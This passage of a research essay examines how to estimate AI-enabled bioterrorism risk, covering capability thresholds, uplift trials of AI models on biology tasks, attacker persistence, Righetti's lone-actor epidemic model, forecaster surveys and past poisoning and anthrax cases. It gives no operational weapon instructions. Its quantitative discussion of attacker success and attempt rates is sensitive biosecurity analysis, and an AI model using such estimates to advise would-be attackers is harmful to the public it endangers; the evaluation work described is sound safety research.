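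Other researchers break an attack into a chain of steps, starting with intention. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, used a seven-step chain to assess ESM3, a protein-design AI model. They judged that access to ESM3 could make four of the steps easier. Intention was not one of them, as one would expect for such a model.

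Qureshi and colleagues name intention but do not estimate how many people have it, although they describe the less powerful groups as diffuse. They argue that making several steps easier shortens the chain and so raises the chance of success. That is correct for someone who has already taken the first step, but the number of additional attacks still depends on how many people have taken it.

Guidance on setting thresholds leaves more room for intent. Raman and colleagues, writing in 2025, considered the motivations of possible attackers when they decided which risks to cover. They describe capability as an "(imperfect) proxy for risk" and recommend that developers estimate how likely a harm is as well as how bad it would be. They also warn that an estimate for a rare catastrophe may produce a very broad range instead of a clear cutoff. This helps explain why companies preferred capability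 thresholds, which they can at least test a model against.

### A decision from September 2026

Anthropic applied its threshold for novel weapons, which it calls CB-2, to a model released in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers two configurations of the model, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 is available for general use and has additional safeguards that prevent it from doing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks.

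Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, a post on the forum LessWrong that assessed the public evidence, found that this conclusion depended mostly on red-teaming, in which people with and without expertise probe a model for dangerous abilities. In these tests, the model failed to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance.

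The finding therefore rests on a description of a team that has money and some scientific support but, without the model, would have to recruit one of a few hundred specialists. Anthropic could decide whether the model replaces that specialist without knowing whether any such team exists. If the model had passed the tests, it would have reached the threshold even if nobody were trying to build a novel weapon.

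That is a coherent way to define a threshold, but it doesn't give a developer enough information to decide how strict its safeguards should be. Blocking biology tasks also hinders legitimate researchers, and the number of attacks it prevents depends partly on how many people would otherwise have attempted one.

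## What do uplift trials assume about motivation?

An uplift trial gives some participants an AI system and others only existing tools, usually web search, and then compares the two groups' success rates. Because researchers recruit participants who have agreed to try, they can't learn from the trial how many other people would ever start. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that an increase in ability can be good or bad, depending on who benefits and to what end.

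Motivation affects the results of uplift trials. Someone who gives up after two failures is less likely to finish than an equally skilled person who keeps going for a year. So although the success rate represents capability in the expected-attacks equation, it depends partly on how badly people want to succeed. Researchers who apply volunteers' success rate to attackers are assuming that attackers would work about as hard and for about as long.

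### Trials on paper and on screen

Most early trials tested planning and knowledge. In 2024 OpenAI ran a trial with 50 experts and 50 students, some of whom had GPT-4 and the internet while the rest had only the internet. According to a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, OpenAI found at most a mild improvement with GPT-4, which could have been due to chance.

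In May 2025 Anthropic reported a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants with the model Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without AI, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high, according to a comparison of trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Anthropic had decided that a fivefold improvement would indicate significant additional risk.

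In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) found this threshold confusing. People without AI had scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would be a score of 125%, which no model could have reached if the maximum was 100%. Ho and Berg could not tell whether 100% was the maximum, because Anthropic had not published the range of scores or the marking scheme. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Opus 4 anyway, as a precaution, which Ho and Berg thought was largely justified.

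A ratio also looks more impressive when the starting point is low. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhang who wrote the attacker taxonomy), a study by the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and others, reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is roughly 3.5 times, so the 4.16 appears to be a ratio of odds, which is somewhat larger than a ratio of probabilities. The gain is about 12 percentage points, whereas Anthropic's 2.53 times implies a gain of about 38 points. The marginal-risk equation uses the difference between two success rates, so the study with the larger ratio is not necessarily the more worrying one.

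Zhang and colleagues ran a trial with 57 participants and eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight sets. They also did better than experts without AI on three of the four sets with expert scores. The exception among the eight was a long virology task for which everyone had received the key scientific paper. The researchers suspect AI mattered less there because nobody had to find the paper. If so, AI was partly a substitute for patience, since a person who searched long enough might have found the paper without it.

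How Zhang and colleagues paid participants shows how hard it is to imitate an attacker. Those who wrote code received $50 an hour and the others $28. Most people on the written tasks were staff who received no bonus for good answers, which the researchers cite as a reason to believe that they did not use AI when they weren't supposed to. But without a bonus, they also had less reason to get the answers right. Participants could also end a task early if they felt they had made no real progress since the last half-hourly checkpoint. An attacker might stop sooner or come back the next day.

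### A trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

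Four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, the trial's main outcome. So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, so the result does not show that AI was useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the 6.6% rate they saw without AI, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

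Hong and colleagues therefore combined all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI slightly reducing the chance of success, but a threefold improvement is unlikely. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped. On 21 of the 22 steps tracked within the tasks, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the group without AI.

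Hong and colleagues warn against treating these results as a worst case for advanced AI. The models are now more than a year old, and people may get better at using them.

Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the protocol, and they attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. They could attempt each task as often as they liked, but they could not study the subject outside the sessions or ask anyone for help. A determined attacker could study for as long as they wanted, but would have to find money, materials and a workspace in secret, whereas the trial provided participants with a fully equipped laboratory.

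Hong and colleagues found little sign that a determined person would get more out of the same AI system by using it more. Participants varied enormously in how much they used AI, but heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the one task on which enough people succeeded to test this. The evidence is weak, because participants chose how much to use AI and those who were struggling may have asked it more questions.

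The same task provides limited evidence about how dropping out affects uplift. Among all participants, 68.8% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. Among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%. Both success rates were higher, but the ratio between them rose only from 1.25 to 1.28. If that held generally, researchers could measure uplift as a ratio in volunteers and apply it to attackers with a different level of commitment. But only 25 people fell below the attendance threshold, and attackers probably give up far more often.

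### How long attackers keep trying

Righetti has tried to estimate how often people who attempt an attack would give up. He counts someone as attempting an attack once they have put in at least a month of effort. He assumes that 32% of these people would last three months, 16% six months and 8% twelve months, so roughly half of those remaining drop out each time the period doubles.

His evidence for this is thin. His colleague Rose Hadshar used public reports to estimate how long plotters had worked on 13 plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and on 14 lone-actor plots, mostly with explosives. At least 23% of the first set and 7% of the second lasted a year. Arrests ended many of these plots, so some might have gone on for longer. But people who lost interest after a few weeks probably never appeared in the records, which makes plotters look more persistent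 than they are.

Righetti also used a survey of biosecurity experts and of forecasters with strong track records, and compared the results with how long people keep to diets and New Year's resolutions. These comparisons show that giving up is normal, but not how terrorists' persistence would differ from dieters'. His 90% range for the share who would last a year is 2% to 30%.

Persistence matters so much because success comes late. The typical survey respondent thought that a science graduate working in a functioning laboratory would have a 0.8% chance of making a known virus within three months, 3.5% within six and 7% within twelve. The table applies these figures to 1,000 science graduates who have each worked for at least a month. For simplicity, it assumes that nobody succeeds in under three months, and that anyone who stops between two of the survey's time points has the chance of success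 given for the earlier one.

| How long they keep trying | People | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 680 | 0% | 0 |
| 3 to 6 months | 160 | 0.8% | 1.3 |
| 6 to 12 months | 80 | 3.5% | 2.8 |
| 12 months or more | 80 | 7% | 5.6 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 9.7 |

The overall success rate is about 1%, which is also Righetti's best guess for science graduates. The people who last a year are 8% of those who start, but they account for 58% of the expected successes. In Righetti's own calculation, their share is 63%, and the share for everyone who lasts at least six months is 85%.

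An analyst who misjudges persistence will therefore misjudge the success rate, however well a trial has measured skill. With the same chances of success at each date, the overall rate would be about 0.4% at the low end of Righetti's range for persistence and about 2.6% at the high end, a more than sixfold difference due entirely to motivation.

### What a short trial can miss

Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial could each put in at most 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work. Righetti counts a person as having made an attempt only after roughly that much effort, and on his figures nearly all the successes would come later. The trial's completion rates were still higher than the survey's 0.8% at three months, probably in part because the researchers had simplified some of the tasks and nobody had to combine them into one continuous project.

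Ho and Berg expected laboratory trials to misjudge uplift in both directions. Such trials may overstate uplift if the task is too simple or if the researchers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. They may understate it because they are short and because real attackers may have more "motivation and grit" than the participants.

The figures in the table show how large these errors could be. If an AI system triples the chance of success for people who stop between three and six months, by getting them past the early obstacles, but doesn't help people who would have got past those obstacles anyway, a three-month trial would find a threefold uplift. Expected successes, however, would rise by only about a quarter, from 9.7 to 12.2. If the system instead helps only with problems that arise late in the work, and doubles the chance of success for people who last a year, the same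 trial would find no uplift, but expected successes would rise by 58%.

There is some evidence for each pattern. In Hong and colleagues' trial, AI helped people start tasks and get further into them but did not clearly help more of them finish, which suggests that it helped with early obstacles. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the scores of people with AI kept improving on most sets of tasks as they worked, while the scores of people without it hardly changed. This suggests that patient users gain more, but the sessions lasted hours, not months.

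AI might also change how long people persist. If twice as many people reached each of the later stages in the table, expected successes would double even if the AI system had taught them nothing. A trial that pays people to attend can't measure this properly, because the pay keeps most of them there with or without AI. The limited evidence is mixed. In Hong and colleagues' study, the groups with and without AI reported similar levels of frustration and effort, and those with AI found it less helpful as the weeks went by. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people with AI expressed more confidence in their written answers but also more frustration.

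Righetti argues that AI could raise novices' success substantially only if it helped people who would otherwise stop after three to six months. He is right about the absolute success rate, which would rise only to about 8% even if AI made all 80 people who last a year succeed. But the claim is too strong in relative terms, since doubling the success of the most persistent people would raise the total by more than half.

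This is a problem for his main scenario. He imagines a three-month trial in which AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus, and he raises the success rate of all science graduates in his model by 10 percentage points, from about 1% to about 11%. But he expects only 32% of attackers to last three months. If those who stopped sooner gained nothing and those who stayed longer gained the full 10 points, the overall success rate would rise by only about 3 points. The rise could be larger if AI also worked quickly enough to help people who leave early, or persuaded them to stay. A three-month trial with paid volunteers would not settle how large the rise would be.

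### Matching participants to attackers

Researchers who design these trials know that volunteers differ from attackers, but most of their advice concerns skill. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that developers sometimes use their own employees or recruit only people with security clearances. Employees may be better with technology than many attackers, and people with clearances may know far more about the subject. Both differences would tend to raise the success rate without AI, and perhaps reduce how much AI could add. Some of the specialists interviewed for the standard recommended collecting data on participants' education, experience with AI, and cognitive or behavioural traits, which could include persistence.

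Chan and colleagues recommend reporting uplift separately for different kinds of user, because a lone novice, an organised group and a laboratory insider would gain different things from the same model. They also want researchers to measure recovery from failure separately from planning and physical execution. That would be useful for studying motivation, because what a person does after an experiment fails depends on both skill and determination.

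Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, suggest paying participants so that their motivation resembles a malicious actor's, although they expect most trials to use college students, who are probably highly motivated already. Pay can get students to attend and make some effort, but it is less clear that it can make them behave like someone who has chosen a malicious goal and is willing to go to prison for it.

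Romero-Severson and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that the number of participants who get AI should be about 1 divided by the probability that an attacker would stop using the AI system after a failed attempt. If that probability is 10%, the trial needs about ten participants with AI, and if it is 2%, about fifty. One way to justify the rule is that an attacker who keeps failing, with a 10% chance of quitting after each failure, will make ten attempts on average, as many as ten participants who try once each. But ten beginners working separately cannot learn from earlier failures as a single attacker can. The rule also requires an estimate of how readily attackers give up, which a trial with volunteers does not supply.

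A more modest improvement would be to report how success rates changed over the trial as well as the final rates. Hong and colleagues did this with curves showing what share of each group had completed each task by each point in the eight weeks. An analyst who thinks most attackers would quit after a month can use the one-month result instead of the final one. The analyst still has to extrapolate for attackers who would persist beyond eight weeks, and according to Righetti's figures they are the most likely to succeed.

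## How are capability results turned into estimates of attacks?

Suppose a trial found that an AI system enabled many more beginners to make a virus. To estimate how much more likely an epidemic had become, an analyst would need several figures that the trial doesn't provide, including how many people would ever try. Righetti estimates each of them in his GovAI report, and he remarked in 2025 that there had been few earlier attempts to do this. He also published his inputs, so anyone can redo the calculation and see how much the result depends on what a trial would measure and how much on assumptions about intent.

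### Six parameters and three groups

Righetti considers attacks in which a lone actor (defined as up to five people) makes a virus and causes an epidemic. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a transmissible disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. His model excludes states, larger groups and diseases such as anthrax, which doesn't normally spread between people, so his figures cover only part of the biological risk from AI. He chose lone actors partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which gives AI the most room to improve their chances.

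The model multiplies six quantities:

- the number of actors, meaning people with a given level of education who could also afford the equipment;
- the laboratory success rate, which is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory if nobody interfered;
- the operational success rate, which is the share of those people who would also overcome the obstacles outside a laboratory, such as avoiding detection;
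- the attempt rate, which Righetti calls the radicalization rate;
- the probability that a release grows into an epidemic;
- the number of deaths if it does.

The first five give the yearly probability of an epidemic, and all six give expected deaths a year. If success means causing an epidemic, the two success rates and the probability of an epidemic would combine into a single success rate in the expected-attacks equation.

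Righetti estimates the first four quantities separately for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates"), and everybody else with enough money. He then imagines that researchers have obtained two results. The first is from the three-month trial already described, in which AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus. The second is that AI helped science graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rated as satisfactory. He assumes that nobody has added further safeguards in response.

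The table gives the central values from his summary. Where he changes a value in the AI scenario, the new value follows the arrow.

| Parameter | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success rate | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success rate | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Attempts a year per million people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
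| Probability that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |

(In Righetti's own tables the third row has the label "would still be caught or stopped", but his text treats these percentages as the share who succeed.)

Righetti keeps the operational success rate the same, even though one of the two imagined results is about planning, because he assumes that two effects of AI roughly cancel. He reasons that the few novices who could make a virus without AI would be unusually able, and so better than most at the operational side as well. AI would bring less able people through the laboratory stage, which lowers the average success rate, but it would also help all of them plan, which raises it.

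Only one change in the table, the rise in science graduates' success rate from 1% to 11%, comes directly from the imagined laboratory trial. Righetti infers the rest. He reasons that an AI system that helps science graduates this much would probably help PhDs too, though by a smaller factor, so he doubles the PhDs' success rate. He also raises the third group's success rate tenfold and doubles the attempt rates of both groups without PhDs.

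### The result and its reviewers

Righetti ran 100,000 simulations, each time drawing every parameter from a range of plausible values, and reported the median result with a 90% interval. The yearly probability of a lone-actor epidemic is 0.15% without AI assistance (0.02% to 1.4%) and about 1.0% in the AI scenario (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 a year (1,200 to 305,000).

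The two intervals for the probability overlap a good deal because most of the uncertainty concerns quantities that are the same in both scenarios. If PhDs attempt attacks ten times as often as Righetti thinks, for example, both figures are too low. The overlap therefore doesn't mean that AI might make no difference.

He also considers a more dangerous scenario in which AI or another technology helps people identify viruses with epidemic potential. He keeps the attempt and success rates from the first AI scenario but raises the probability of an epidemic to 30% and the average death toll from 2.5 million to 10 million. The yearly probability rises only slightly further, to 1.3%, while expected deaths reach 52,000 a year.

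Six subject experts and five superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, then reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median probability was 0.1% without AI and 0.6% in the first AI scenario. Their median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. (A version of Righetti's abstract on GovAI's website also gives probabilities of 0.1% and 0.6%, without explaining why they differ from the ones in the report itself.)

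This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and were adjusting his model, so they probably stayed closer to his answers than if they had started from nothing. He acknowledges this problem. He did choose experts who had published different views, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, picked the superforecasters without his knowing what they thought. But the individual answers varied much more than the medians show. For some parameters, one reviewer's whole range lay above another's.

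### Redoing the arithmetic

Multiplying the central values in the table gives each group's contribution to the yearly probability of an epidemic. For PhDs without AI, for example, it is 150,000 × 20% × 67% × 0.3 per million × 20%, or about 0.12%. The last column shows what happens if AI changes the laboratory success rates as Righetti assumes but nobody becomes more inclined to try.

| Group | Without AI | AI scenario | AI scenario with attempt rates unchanged |
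|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.12% | 0.24% | 0.24% |
| Science graduates | 0.04% | 0.87% | 0.44% |
| Others | 0.01% | 0.26% | 0.13% |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | 0.17% | 1.38% | 0.81% |

The totals of 0.17% and 1.4% are a little higher than Righetti's 0.15% and 1.0% because medians from a simulation do not multiply or add up exactly. His median yearly probabilities of an attack, whether or not it causes an epidemic, are 0.35% for PhDs, 0.1% for science graduates and 0.05% for others. These add up to 0.5%, but his median for all three groups together is 1%. The combined median is higher because each group's estimate has a small chance of being very high, and with three groups it is more likely that at least one of them is.

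Part of the gap also comes from an inconsistency in the report. Its summary gives non-PhDs an operational success rate of 33%, but later tables give 26%. With 26%, the totals are 0.16% without AI, 1.1% in the AI scenario, and 0.7% in the AI scenario if attempt rates stay the same.

The summary's figures show the risk rising by 1.20 percentage points. The doubling of attempt rates accounts for 0.57 of those points, or 47% (46% using the later tables' figures). The estimated increase would therefore be nearly halved if AI made people more capable without making more of them try.

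The part of the increase that rests directly on the imagined laboratory trial is smaller still. If science graduates' success rate rises to 11% and nothing else changes, the total goes from 0.17% to 0.57%, a third of the full increase. Even this may be an overestimate, because some attackers may give up early. If so many did that science graduates' overall success rate rose by only about 3 points, the total would reach about 0.29%.

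The central values imply about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide before accounting for any effect of AI. Under these values, people with a biology PhD make fewer than 2% of the attempts but account for about 70% of the risk, because they are much more likely to succeed. People with neither a biology PhD nor a science degree make three quarters of the attempts and account for less than 8% of the risk.

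In Righetti's AI scenario, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people belong to groups that he thinks attempt attacks less often.

### Why the attempt rate doubles

Righetti's overview of the parameters lists AI's effect on the attempt rate as "n/a", with a note that one could consider AI making bioterrorism more salient. He explains the doubling later, in a footnote to the results, where he suggests that more people might be willing to try if they know that AI greatly improves their chances.

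He cites no evidence for the factor of two. He also leaves the PhDs' attempt rate unchanged, although their chance of success doubles too. This is defensible because their gain is much smaller than the other groups', but he doesn't explain it in the footnote.

The choice of factor has a large effect on the estimated risk. If the attempt rates of the two groups without PhDs rose fivefold instead of twofold, the risk in the AI scenario would be 3.1% a year. The reviewers disagreed about whether to raise the rates. One expected attempts to become more common in every group, with perhaps the biggest increase among science graduates. Another considered raising the rates but decided this was too speculative, and two more made the same point.

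Doubling the attempt rates matters this much only because it multiplies a success rate that has already risen. Without improved capability, the same doubling would raise the total from 0.17% to 0.23%. Righetti found a similar interaction when he varied the figures for science graduates in his simulations. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised only their attempt rate, to 1 per million. Expected deaths exceeded 100,000 when he raised both.

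He concludes that leaving out such interactions could produce a large underestimate. That is a good reason to include a possible increase in attempts, but it can't justify assuming a particular size. A reader who sees only the headline, in which a trial result leads to a risk of 1.0% a year, could easily think the trial accounts for the whole increase in risk. Publishing two results, one with attempt rates held at the baseline and one with the assumed increase, would be clearer.

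### When errors about intent cancel

An analyst who has no idea how many people want to cause an epidemic can still learn something from the model. Suppose that Righetti's attempt rates are all wrong by the same factor, *k*, so that the true rate in each group is *k* times his estimate. Every group's contribution to the risk is then also *k* times his estimate, both before and after AI improves success rates. In the ratio of the two totals, *k* cancels:

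**Risk after ÷ risk before = (*k* × estimated risk after) ÷ (*k* × estimated risk before) = estimated risk after ÷ estimated risk before**

With the baseline attempt rates, the central values give a ratio of 4.7. An advantage of relative estimates is that this ratio would be the same if people in every group were ten or a hundred times less inclined to attack.

If true attempt rates are *k* times the estimated rates, the increase in absolute risk is also *k* times the estimate. At Righetti's baseline attempt rates, AI adds 0.64 percentage points a year, and at a tenth of those rates it adds 0.064.

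The cancellation also requires *k* to be the same for every group. The overall ratio is a weighted average of the improvements in the groups' success rates, and the weights are the groups' shares of the original risk:

**Overall ratio = sum over groups of (share of original risk × factor by which the group's success rate rises)**

PhDs account for 69.6% of the original risk, science graduates for 22.8% and others for 7.6%. Their success rates rise by factors of 2, 11 and 10, so total risk rises by a factor of 0.696 × 2 + 0.228 × 11 + 0.076 × 10, or about 4.7. Changing the groups' relative attempt rates changes their shares of the original risk, and therefore this factor. The table uses Righetti's capability gains and varies only the relative attempt rates, assuming that AI makes no one more inclined to try.

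| Attempt rates | Risk before | Risk after | Ratio | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's baseline | 0.17% | 0.81% | 4.7 | 0.64 |
| Ten times lower in every group | 0.017% | 0.081% | 4.7 | 0.064 |
| Ten times lower among PhDs only | 0.065% | 0.59% | 9.1 | 0.53 |
| Ten times higher among PhDs only | 1.3% | 3.0% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Only PhDs try | 0.12% | 0.24% | 2 | 0.12 |
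| Only science graduates try | 0.04% | 0.44% | 11 | 0.40 |

The same AI system doubles the risk if all would-be attackers have biology PhDs, and raises it elevenfold if they are all science graduates. These are extreme cases, but the third and fourth rows stay within Righetti's 90% interval for the PhDs' attempt rate, 0.03 to 3 per million. As the rate rises across that range, the ratio falls from 9.1 to 2.4. So even a purely relative estimate depends on how intent is distributed, though not on the total amount of it.

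A smaller ratio can also accompany a larger increase in risk. If PhDs attempt attacks ten times as often as Righetti assumes, the ratio falls by half but the increase in yearly risk nearly triples. This is because many more capable people are then trying, and doubling their success rate adds more risk than a large proportional gain among people who rarely succeed.

Sandberg and Nelson explored the balance between weak and strong attackers in a 2020 model. Righetti says he built on this model, among others. Qureshi and colleagues summarise its main assumption as a power-law distribution of actors, with very many weak actors and few powerful ones. Their argument about shortening an attacker's chain of steps also comes from this model.

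An invented example shows why the length of the chain matters. Suppose there are 1,000 weak actors for every strong one, all equally likely to try. A weak actor has a 30% chance of completing each step, and a strong one has a 90% chance. With seven steps, a weak actor succeeds about once in 4,600 attempts and a strong one almost half the time, so the strong actor is about twice as dangerous as the 1,000 weak ones combined. If AI removes four steps, a weak actor succeeds 2.7% of the time and a strong one 73% of the time, so the weak actors combined are 37 times as dangerous as the strong one.

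The example assumes that all the actors are equally likely to attempt an attack. If the strong actor were 50 times as likely to try as each weak one, it would still be the greater danger after AI had removed the four steps. An analyst can use a model of this type to show that AI shifts risk towards weaker actors, but also needs the actors' relative attempt rates to tell whether the weaker ones have become the main danger.

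### Asking forecasters for the total

Another way to convert a capability result into a risk estimate is to ask people how learning of it would change their forecasts. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) put such questions to 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading general forecasters in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. Righetti also used this survey for some of his parameters, so his model and the survey are not independent.

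The respondents estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which AI models had achieved some result by early 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its study, the median expert's initial estimate was 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The 1.25% estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies adopted protections against jailbreaks and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

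The first of these conditions already holds. Most respondents had expected AI to match the best virologists on the test only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model could do it by April 2025. If their forecasts are taken literally, the median expert's estimate should then have risen from 0.3% to 1.5%. The experts might not have raised their estimates that much, because people who find a test easier to pass than they expected may decide that passing it means less.

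These forecasts are not directly comparable with Righetti's results. They count only epidemics at least ten times as deadly, which are less likely, but the epidemics need not be caused by a lone actor. More importantly, each respondent gave one number for the whole risk, so the forecasts do not show whether the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% partly reflects a belief that more people would attempt an attack. The medians also may not reflect any one respondent's reasoning.

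One result is still informative about intent. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a virus, and only about 1% could before (Righetti's figure for science graduates), their success rate would rise about fiftyfold. The median expert's risk forecast rose only about fourfold. If nothing else changed, the formula for the overall ratio implies that non-experts contributed about 6% of the original risk. In Righetti's model, the two groups without PhDs contribute 30%. The experts may have thought that non-experts seldom try, that other obstacles would stop them, or that most of the risk comes from states and organised groups. The published medians are consistent with all three explanations.

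Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues reported (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Before seeing the results, the median respondent expected 27% of the participants with AI to complete the three central tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists were the furthest off, with a median of 40%.

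The respondents also estimated the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, defined as one with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty of them didn't change their forecast. Some may have thought the risk depended mainly on people more skilled than the participants, or on accidents, which counted as human-caused but aren't affected by the number of would-be attackers.

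Parry and colleagues then asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of people without it. The median forecast for an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold improvement among novices roughly doubled the expected risk. The weighted average would give a similar result if novices accounted for between a quarter and a third of the original risk, although forecasters may also have doubted that success on three tasks translates fully into success at a real attack.

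The spread of opinion matters at least as much as these medians. In the first round, a quarter of respondents put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more. If someone at 0.005% and someone at 1% both thought an AI system doubled the risk, the first would think it added a 1 in 20,000 chance of an outbreak each year and the second a 1 in 100 chance.

### Decisions that need the absolute figure

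A ratio is enough for a developer choosing between two equally burdensome safeguards against the same attackers, but not for deciding whether either is worth the burden. Respondents to Williams and colleagues' survey estimated that the combined measures would cut yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points if half of non-experts could make a virus. If the respondents overestimated everyone's intent tenfold, and most of the risk comes from deliberate attacks, the same measures would cut risk by less than a tenth of a point, while placing the same burden on legitimate researchers and DNA suppliers.

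Governments also need absolute figures when they compare biological attacks with other dangers. Righetti places his estimates on a chart adapted from Britain's National Risk Register, which sorts risks by likelihood and impact. He finds that the AI scenario moves lone-actor epidemics into a more worrying category. The same sevenfold rise from a much lower baseline might not have changed their category.

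Righetti also argues that his first AI scenario meets OpenAI's definition of "severe harm", but this is harder to judge. His summary describes the definition as $100 billion of damage, while the wording he quotes later covers harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage". The scenario adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. He values each death at about $8.75 million, a figure from the US emergency management agency, for a total of roughly $100 billion.

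The definition, as quoted, covers the size of a harm but not its likelihood. Any epidemic in Righetti's model would meet it, and would have done so before AI existed, because he counts only outbreaks with more than 10,000 deaths. To assess risk, he compares the definition with the expected harm in a year, which is sensible but makes the result depend directly on the attempt rates.

His estimate is also close to the financial threshold. If the attempt rates stayed at the baseline, the increase would shrink to about 6,300 deaths a year, or $55 billion. The reviewers' medians imply an increase of 6,000 deaths, or about $52 billion. With attempt rates ten times lower in every group, and the same assumed doubling, the increase would be 1,200 deaths, or about $10 billion. All three figures fall below the financial threshold, though the first two would still count as "thousands of people".

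There is also reason to think Righetti's figure is too low. His "expected deaths" appear to be the medians of his simulations, but expected harm is the average, which a few enormous death tolls can push far above the median. If his results follow a lognormal distribution, the long-tailed curve he uses for many of his inputs, the averages would be about four times the medians, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year without AI and 58,000 with it. The additional deaths would then be valued at more than $400 billion a year, well above the threshold.

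That average depends heavily on the highest values that Righetti considers possible. He says his intervals are wide mainly because of uncertainty about the worst epidemics and about how often biology PhDs would attempt an attack. His best guess for PhDs amounts to one serious attempt somewhere in the world about every 22 years, and the top of his range amounts to one about every two years.

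## Who wants biological weapons, and how well is that known?

To estimate how often people try to start epidemics, analysts need a count of those who have tried. That count is close to zero, so they reason from people who wanted something similar, such as poisoners, terrorist groups that sought anthrax, and governments with weapons programmes. How much analysts can learn from these cases about the wish to start an epidemic depends on what those people wanted and why they chose their weapons.

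### What past attackers wanted

In 1984, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in an Oregon town with salmonella and made about 750 people ill. They hoped to win a county election for their own candidates by keeping voters at home, so a disease that spread beyond the county would not have helped them.

The FBI suspected that Bruce Ivins, who researched anthrax for the US Army, sent the anthrax letters of 2001, but he died before any trial. According to Righetti, the suspected motive was to win political support for continuing his anthrax vaccine research. If so, Ivins needed to frighten people and had no reason to want an epidemic. He already had the relevant expertise and became a threat when his intent changed.

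People who send ricin, a plant toxin, often have a particular target or grievance. CNN's *Ricin Fast Facts* (2026) lists a 2003 letter whose sender demanded that planned changes to truck drivers' sleep and work schedules be dropped. A woman who mailed ricin to President Trump from Canada in 2020 told him to withdraw from that year's election. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, she had also proposed on Twitter that someone shoot him, and border officials found her with a loaded gun.

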